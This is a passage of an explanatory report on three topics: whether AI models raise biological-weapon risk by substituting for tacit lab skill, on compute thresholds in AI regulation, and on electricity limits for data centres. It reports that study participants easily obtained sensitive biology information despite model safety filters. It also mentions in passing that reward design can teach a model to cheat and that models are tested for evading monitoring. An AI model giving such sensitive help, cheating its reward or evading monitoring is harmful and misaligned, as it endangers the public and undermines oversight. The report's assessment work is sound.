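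Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams hold tacit knowledge that no single member has, and that much of it disappears when the team splits up. An AI model that tutors one person would replace only part of this knowledge. A novice also can't tell when the model's advice is wrong.

The factory staff were professionals with state backing, so their difficulties are good evidence that instructions alone are not enough. But they eventually succeeded, so the case shows that missing skill can delay production by years without ruling it out. The factory was also producing for a national arsenal, and a small group might attempt something much more modest.

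Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-known failure outside government. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In the 1990s its members sprayed what they believed was a biological weapon from a Tokyo rooftop, and harmed nobody. Olvera blames the specialists' inexperience. They were qualified, but not in the work they were attempting, and they did not know how to check one stage before moving on to the next.

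Aum shows that money and degrees don't guarantee a capability, but one case can't show how often such groups fail. A commenter on Olvera's essay thought the cult was freakishly incompetent and doubted that other groups would be as bad. But secrecy makes bad management more likely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that covert programmes usually organise themselves in ways that hinder learning, as Iraq's centrifuge project did.

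### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025) that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated and that belief in it makes safety tests misleading. A tester who assumes that attackers need tacit knowledge no AI model can supply may judge a model safe even though its instructions are correct and usable.

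Brent and McKelvey rely mainly on a case study of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and on conversations with three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They judged that all three models gave accurate guidance through a laboratory procedure relevant to making a weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can carry out a demanding technical project. But it comes from chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive, and either side can find examples to support its view, since some amateurs have succeeded and groups such as Aum have failed. The conversations show that the models could describe the work correctly. The two sides disagree about whether a correct description is enough, and the conversations can't settle that because nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. The paper gives good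 reason to stop treating tacit knowledge as a proven barrier, but only weak evidence that the barrier is low.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one term, "tacit knowledge", for skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) try to separate these skills in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and base their estimates on laboratory experience. They think a novice can learn basic manual skills in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

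Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, and that these are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, though, so we can infer little from the figure about people working alone.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of people working alone, run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Earlier published trials of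 this kind had involved ten people or fewer.

Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how. All five tasks used low-risk materials, and three of them, the "core" tasks, together stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

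| Share who succeeded | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Easiest core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |

The first row was the main measure, which the team registered in advance. It represents four people with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

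Other results suggested a smaller benefit. People with AI finished the easiest core task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the AI group was an estimated 1.42 times as likely as the internet group to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85 per cent probability that AI helped at all. But the team chose this analysis after the trial, partly because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the registered measure would have been.

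The internet group's results matter as much for the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the group completed the easiest core task with no teacher and no AI, and five people completed all three core tasks. The team had expected even the easiest one to be hard, because people traditionally learn the skills for it from a mentor. So hands-on skill is within a novice's reach. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some knowledge that is hard to convey in writing is easier to convey on video.

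### What four successes against five can exclude

With so few successes, one or two people can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent, the higher of the two.

The trial rules out a high success rate for novices like these, with those models, within eight weeks. If the true rate with AI were 13 per cent or more, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would be less than one in 40. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. If the true rate with AI were 27 per cent, the chance of so few successes would be about one in a million.

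We can learn much less from the trial about the ratio between the groups' success rates, because the internet group's true rate is uncertain too. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. For example, true rates of 4 per cent without AI and 8 per cent with it would fit the results quite well. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them.

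A doubling could matter even at these low rates. If a thousand novices tried, an increase from 4 to 8 per cent would mean 80 successes instead of 40. An average also hides differences between people. If success on the second and third core tasks had been independent, only about 2 per cent of the internet group would have completed both, but at least 6.6 per cent did. A few people were evidently much more capable or persistent than the rest, and they matter more for security than the typical participant.

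None of these rates is the probability that a novice could make a weapon. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. A finished agent must also still be turned into a weapon, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the later stages each need different skills. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

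### Why novices did better at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, all done entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Despite safety filters, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

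The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, and 47 people with a scientific background did the programming tasks, usually one task each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so a novice who beat them is not necessarily an expert. Still, the performance gap between people with and without AI is too large to dismiss.

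The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is different from doing it. But hands-on work is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI 28 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent by themselves. Some of that gap exists because the novices used older models, but they also got less out of those models than they could have.

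Active Site's participants had the same trouble. Forty per cent of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI came to think it was helping them less. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

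A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that wrong answers caused many of the failures. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, focusing on one decision that people make on a computer before any handwork begins. The original records seemed to show that 56 people in the AI group had got it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the handwork itself may have been 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent (12 out of 56) implied by the original records.

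The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because people who planned correctly were probably better at the handwork too. But the finding still changes what we can conclude from the trial about tacit knowledge, because developers can correct bad advice by making better models, while a novice's poor manual skill limits how much any model can help.

### Help for experts

The trial tested novices, so its result does not apply to experts. A trained biologist already has the basic hand skills, but may instead be limited by a lack of time or of knowledge in a related speciality, and AI may be able to help more with those than with hand skills. Experts are also better at spotting wrong answers. In the first version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey complained that safety tests overlook the help AI gives to people who are already skilled.

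Experts are far fewer than novices, but each starts much closer to being able to make a biological weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says biological attacks are rare partly because people with the motive seldom have the skill. AI could weaken that protection by giving skill to people with the motive, or by helping the few who already have both do more.

Luca Righetti, another senior author of the Active Site trial, discusses experts in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He argues that experts need to be tested in separate trials, and that these will be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new. The trials would also need stricter oversight, because a successful one might itself produce dangerous knowledge.

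### Models since mid-2025

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that public language models did not meaningfully add to the risk already posed by the internet. Developers no longer take that view of their best models. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare expert talent, which it considers the limiting factor for new weapons. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 and has put biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the more widely released version.

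This is a judgement about risk, not a measurement of what novices can do in a laboratory. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment, notes that the assessment now depends on whether the model can replace or speed up experts, because Anthropic already assumes that novices get significant help. MCNAIR wants larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

Other evidence suggests that models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants and handle badly worded questions better. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

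No laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Righetti wants such a trial every six months, and four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running. He considers that trial's $1.9 million cost affordable and says the main shortage is of people who can run such studies. Until someone repeats the trial, the 5.2 per cent figure applies to models that are more than a year out of date.

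A larger effect would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Besides skill, an attacker needs a motive, materials and a working organisation.

Machines might also substitute for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and direct the equipment that carries them out. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill, but other people still needed that skill to build it, prepare its supplies and deal with some of its breakdowns. Its builders did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous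 work.

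## Training compute as a threshold for dangerous AI

Export controls on chips rest on the assumption that dangerous AI needs a great deal of computing power. Some AI laws rest on the same assumption and apply special duties to models that took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

This amount is the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so

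pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American one. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, which adds to the total.

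### What the thresholds are for

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, assess the dangers and report serious incidents. In the United States, the Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a reporting rule in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump revoked that rule in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

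The reasoning was that more training compute had reliably produced more capable models, and the models of 2023 did not seem capable of catastrophic harm. A model trained with no more compute than those was therefore unlikely to be dangerous, but one trained with much more might be.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds at length in 2024, describe training compute as only a first filter. They say regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what the developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because very large training runs are expensive and hard to hide. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Few organisations can afford that, so the rules don't affect small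 companies and universities.

A first filter can wrongly catch some harmless models at little cost beyond paperwork. It fails if dangerous models pass underneath it.

### Claude models under the line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that many took considerably less. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure covers all stages of training.

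"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more compute, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. So the disclosure doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic judged could help someone make a known biological weapon, crossed the American threshold. It does show that a company can reach the front of the field without crossing it.

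Kaplan also published figures that separate a model's pretraining from its final capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives these numbers:

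| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points with no change in loss. By comparison, the score rose by 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 2026. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

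Kaplan used these figures to argue against limiting models by their pretraining loss. The figures are less direct evidence about training compute, because the later stages that raised the scores also use compute, which SB 53 counts. But at the time, those stages generally used much less compute than pretraining, as Barnett (2025) noted in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Capability therefore probably rose by more than the added compute would suggest.

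GPT-5 is a more direct example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the weaker model it followed. One reason was a shortage of chips. An Epoch analyst calculated that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's processors for three months. The other reason was that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute.

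In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show hardly any change in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. But Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models using different data, so measurement error is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

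### How quickly the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. To track it, researchers need a measure of performance that works for both old and new models. A single test doesn't work for both, because every recent model gets full marks if the test is easy and every old model gets zero if it is hard.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by fitting one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D, and assumed that

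score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

From such a scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

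C₀ / gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 6 each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The requirement will fall below 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6). The original run used 25,000 H100s for four months, and a run two years later will need about 700 for the same length of time.

Other estimates of g are lower:

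| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier estimate, cited by Barnett | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

The middle figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). On any of these estimates, a fixed threshold becomes ten times too high within about two years. In the terms of a missing-prerequisite argument, the required amount of compute, q, keeps shrinking while the law treats it as constant.

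This matters for treaties as well as laws. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithmic advances. The proposal assumed that this would be safe because inspectors would watch every computing centre large enough to use them. If a few hundred chips are enough, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. Nesov is less alarmed because he guesses that the efficiency gains of 2026 reduce the compute needed by only about a factor of three, in which case a model as good as Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

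The long extrapolation is also doubtful because the estimates are averages, and some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An improvement that helps at 10²⁶ FLOP might do little at 10²⁴. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who kept increasing their compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers gained far less. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had looked for a related effect, a change in how quickly performance improves with scale, and found it negligible.

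If the newer result is right, the required compute will fall more slowly as it gets lower. But the pattern may reflect which methods researchers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

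### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning

Capability can rise without more pretraining compute, and better pretraining methods are only part of the reason. Developers also have three substitutes for more pretraining, and compute thresholds treat each one differently.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. This is how developers turned models like GPT-4o into reasoning models like o1. It depends on pretraining, because there is nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps after pretraining, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's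 view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A threshold on total training compute includes reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally, however much capability it adds.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student learns from worked answers instead of discovering everything from raw text, so it needs much less compute than its teacher did. This works only if a stronger model exists and the developer has access to its answers, so distillation helps followers more than leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and other ways of following, such as copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. The amount of compute the first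 developer needed is therefore a poor guide to how much a follower needs.

A model can also reason for longer before answering, by writing out intermediate steps, trying different approaches and checking its work. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. None of this counts as training compute. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly raises capability without improving pretraining loss.

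Someone with a model below the threshold can therefore make it more capable on a few important problems by using more computation on each. Doing this for millions of problems at once would still take a great many chips. As with Iraq's magnets, an inefficient method may be enough for a first success but not for large-scale use.

### The brain as an existence proof

All these estimates are based on the methods today's AI companies use. Anyone who claims that human-level AI will always need enormous computing power has to account for the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb.

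Comparing a brain with a computer means estimating how many operations a second would reproduce what the brain does. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the published estimates and interviewed neuroscientists. One of his methods counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each of which carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is

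- at the low end, 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second
- at the high end, 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, about the top speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ per second at under 10 per cent.

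A person learns with the same brain, so the figure also gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. This is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, thinks the requirement is towards the low end. He argues that much of a brain cell's complexity is there to make a slow, noisy biological part work reliably, and that a chip could run the same learning method without copying it. He thinks about 10¹⁴ operations a second would probably be enough, which a single good gaming graphics card can supply. He expects a more brain-like kind of AI to replace today's language models, and thinks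 it could become very capable with little training compute. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, thirty years of learning comes to 10²³ operations, which eight H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed could do in about a year.

The main objection is that a baby does not start from nothing. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that learns well, and a fair estimate might include the computation that took. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, put it at about 10⁴¹ operations, which no computer could perform. Byrnes's side can answer that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, far too little to store what an adult knows, so evolution must have supplied mostly a good way of learning. Researchers may be able to find one faster than natural selection did, but they have not found it yet. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears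 perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence.

Another objection is that nobody knows which details of brain cells matter. If chemical processes inside each cell do much of the brain's computing, counting only the signals between cells gives too low a figure. Carlsmith allowed for this, which is one reason his range is so wide.

The brain is strong evidence that physics does not require 10²⁶ operations for human-level intelligence, and fairly good evidence that it does not require 10²⁵. But like the ribosome, it doesn't show engineers how to build anything similar, and Byrnes's low figures apply only if someone discovers the method. Regulators can't use the brain to predict when a small computer will be enough, but it is a reason not to call any model safe merely because its training compute was low.

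### The compute that research needs

Finding more efficient training methods also takes compute, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and many ideas fail. If compute is the main limit on this research, then restricting chips also slows the discovery of methods that need fewer of them.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this idea on past discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, had used. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the experiments would have fitted under various limits.

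About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100s. GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations used almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests.

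Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than it estimates, perhaps much more. But researchers under a limit would have used compute more carefully. The study also does not weigh innovations by importance, so a strict limit that blocked half of them might not block half of the progress. It would block more than half if the most valuable innovations work only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

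The requirements have also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that used a significant amount of compute. If that growth continued, the typical such innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations. A strict limit would therefore slow research more in 2028 than it would have in the past, although 10²⁴ is still only a hundredth of the American threshold.

Whitfill and colleagues make the case that compute is what matters most. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Their model has two parts:

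Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first part of the model, the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. In the second, efficiency grows with experimental compute, E. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Because both parts depend on compute, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow after about 2028. On that projection, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if the earlier trend continued.

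The result depends on the assumption that experiments limit progress and researchers don't. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version that includes human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But it has the number of researchers growing by a factor of only 1.6 a year, and research labour could grow faster now that AI systems do research themselves. With the same estimates, if the effective amount of research labour rose tenfold every year while compute stayed constant, efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of about 10^0.64, or 4.3, a year. That assumes labour can keep replacing experiments however scarce compute becomes relative to labour, which it may not.

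The first evidence from inside a leading company points towards faster progress. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

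Anthropic also has far more compute than any single training run uses, so its progress doesn't show what a small laboratory could do. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and generate training data. He also thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Both can be true, because a company may use most of its research compute to find a training recipe and much less for the final run. A shortage of chips, like China's, can therefore slow discovery even when no single run is especially large. It does less to slow an actor who already has the recipe, and a threshold for single runs doesn't count the compute used for research.

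### A lower line, or a different measure

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks this would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because Anthropic trains more efficiently. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the change offsets about 1.3 years of progress. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more old, harmless models. Llama 3.1 is already above 10²⁵, though much newer models trained with less compute can outperform it.

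Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which does fall when algorithms improve. In November 2026 he reported that OpenAI's models had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further leaps at around 0.7. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so such a limit would need a wide margin.

Kaplan objects that a loss limit would be easy to game. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could make the number look worse with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He would track loss as an early warning, along with post-training capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up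 AI research.

These measures indicate danger more directly than training compute does, but most require a finished model. A developer knows its planned compute before training begins, so a regulator can still use a threshold to decide which projects to ask about in advance. Inspectors would then need access to models that companies use internally but have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies and test such models.

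## Electricity for AI data centres

Since 2025, many analysts have argued that a shortage of electricity will hold AI back. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Goldman Sachs had warned that the American grid could choke the AI industry's growth. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the main limit on American computing power. Late in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* suggested that the greatest threat to growth in 2026 might be a shortage of jet engines, which developers were using as generators.

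The best version of the argument is that companies can build data centres faster than the grid can supply them. According to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), a data centre takes one to two years to build, but the grid takes three to seven years to supply it. If data centres have no other source of power, AI can grow only as fast as the grid does, however many chips companies buy.

### Physics and fuel

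Physics does set a minimum energy for computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The minimum energy for an operation depends on how many bits it erases. Combining two 16-bit numbers into one erases at least 16 bits. If it erases only 16, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum. Ordinary circuits also erase bits at each intermediate step, but even if an operation erases a thousand bits, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

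Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the chips would reach Landauer's bound in 37 to 49 years, depending on which minimum applies, so the bound does not affect whether AI can grow over the next decade. Chip designers will probably meet other obstacles first, such as the energy needed to move data along wires. Large gains still seem possible, because an H100 uses about 35 times as much energy per operation as the human brain, on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

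Fuel is not the main problem either. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 billion in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. American developers who build their own power plants mostly burn natural gas. One campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 megawatts. At that rate, 75 gigawatts of such plants running at full capacity would burn about 15 billion cubic feet a day, roughly a seventh of American gas production. The country would not run out of gas, but prices would probably rise.

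### Waiting for the grid

The shortage exists because equipment and connections arrive slowly. The waiting times below come from Rabobank, the IEA, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its partners. The SemiAnalysis study is *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* summarises the Oak Ridge report.

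| Item | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | 1–2 years | Rabobank |
| Grid connection | 3–7 years | Rabobank |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | IEA |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | over 5 years for some models | The Vanguard USA |

Factories cannot keep up with demand for turbines. National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies* cites an estimate of 110 gigawatts of orders worldwide against 60 to 70 gigawatts of manufacturing capacity.

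The queues for grid connections are also long. In Texas, large electricity users had asked to connect 63 gigawatts by the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts a year later, and data centres made up 77 per cent of the total. Such queues overstate real demand because applying has been cheap and many projects never go ahead.

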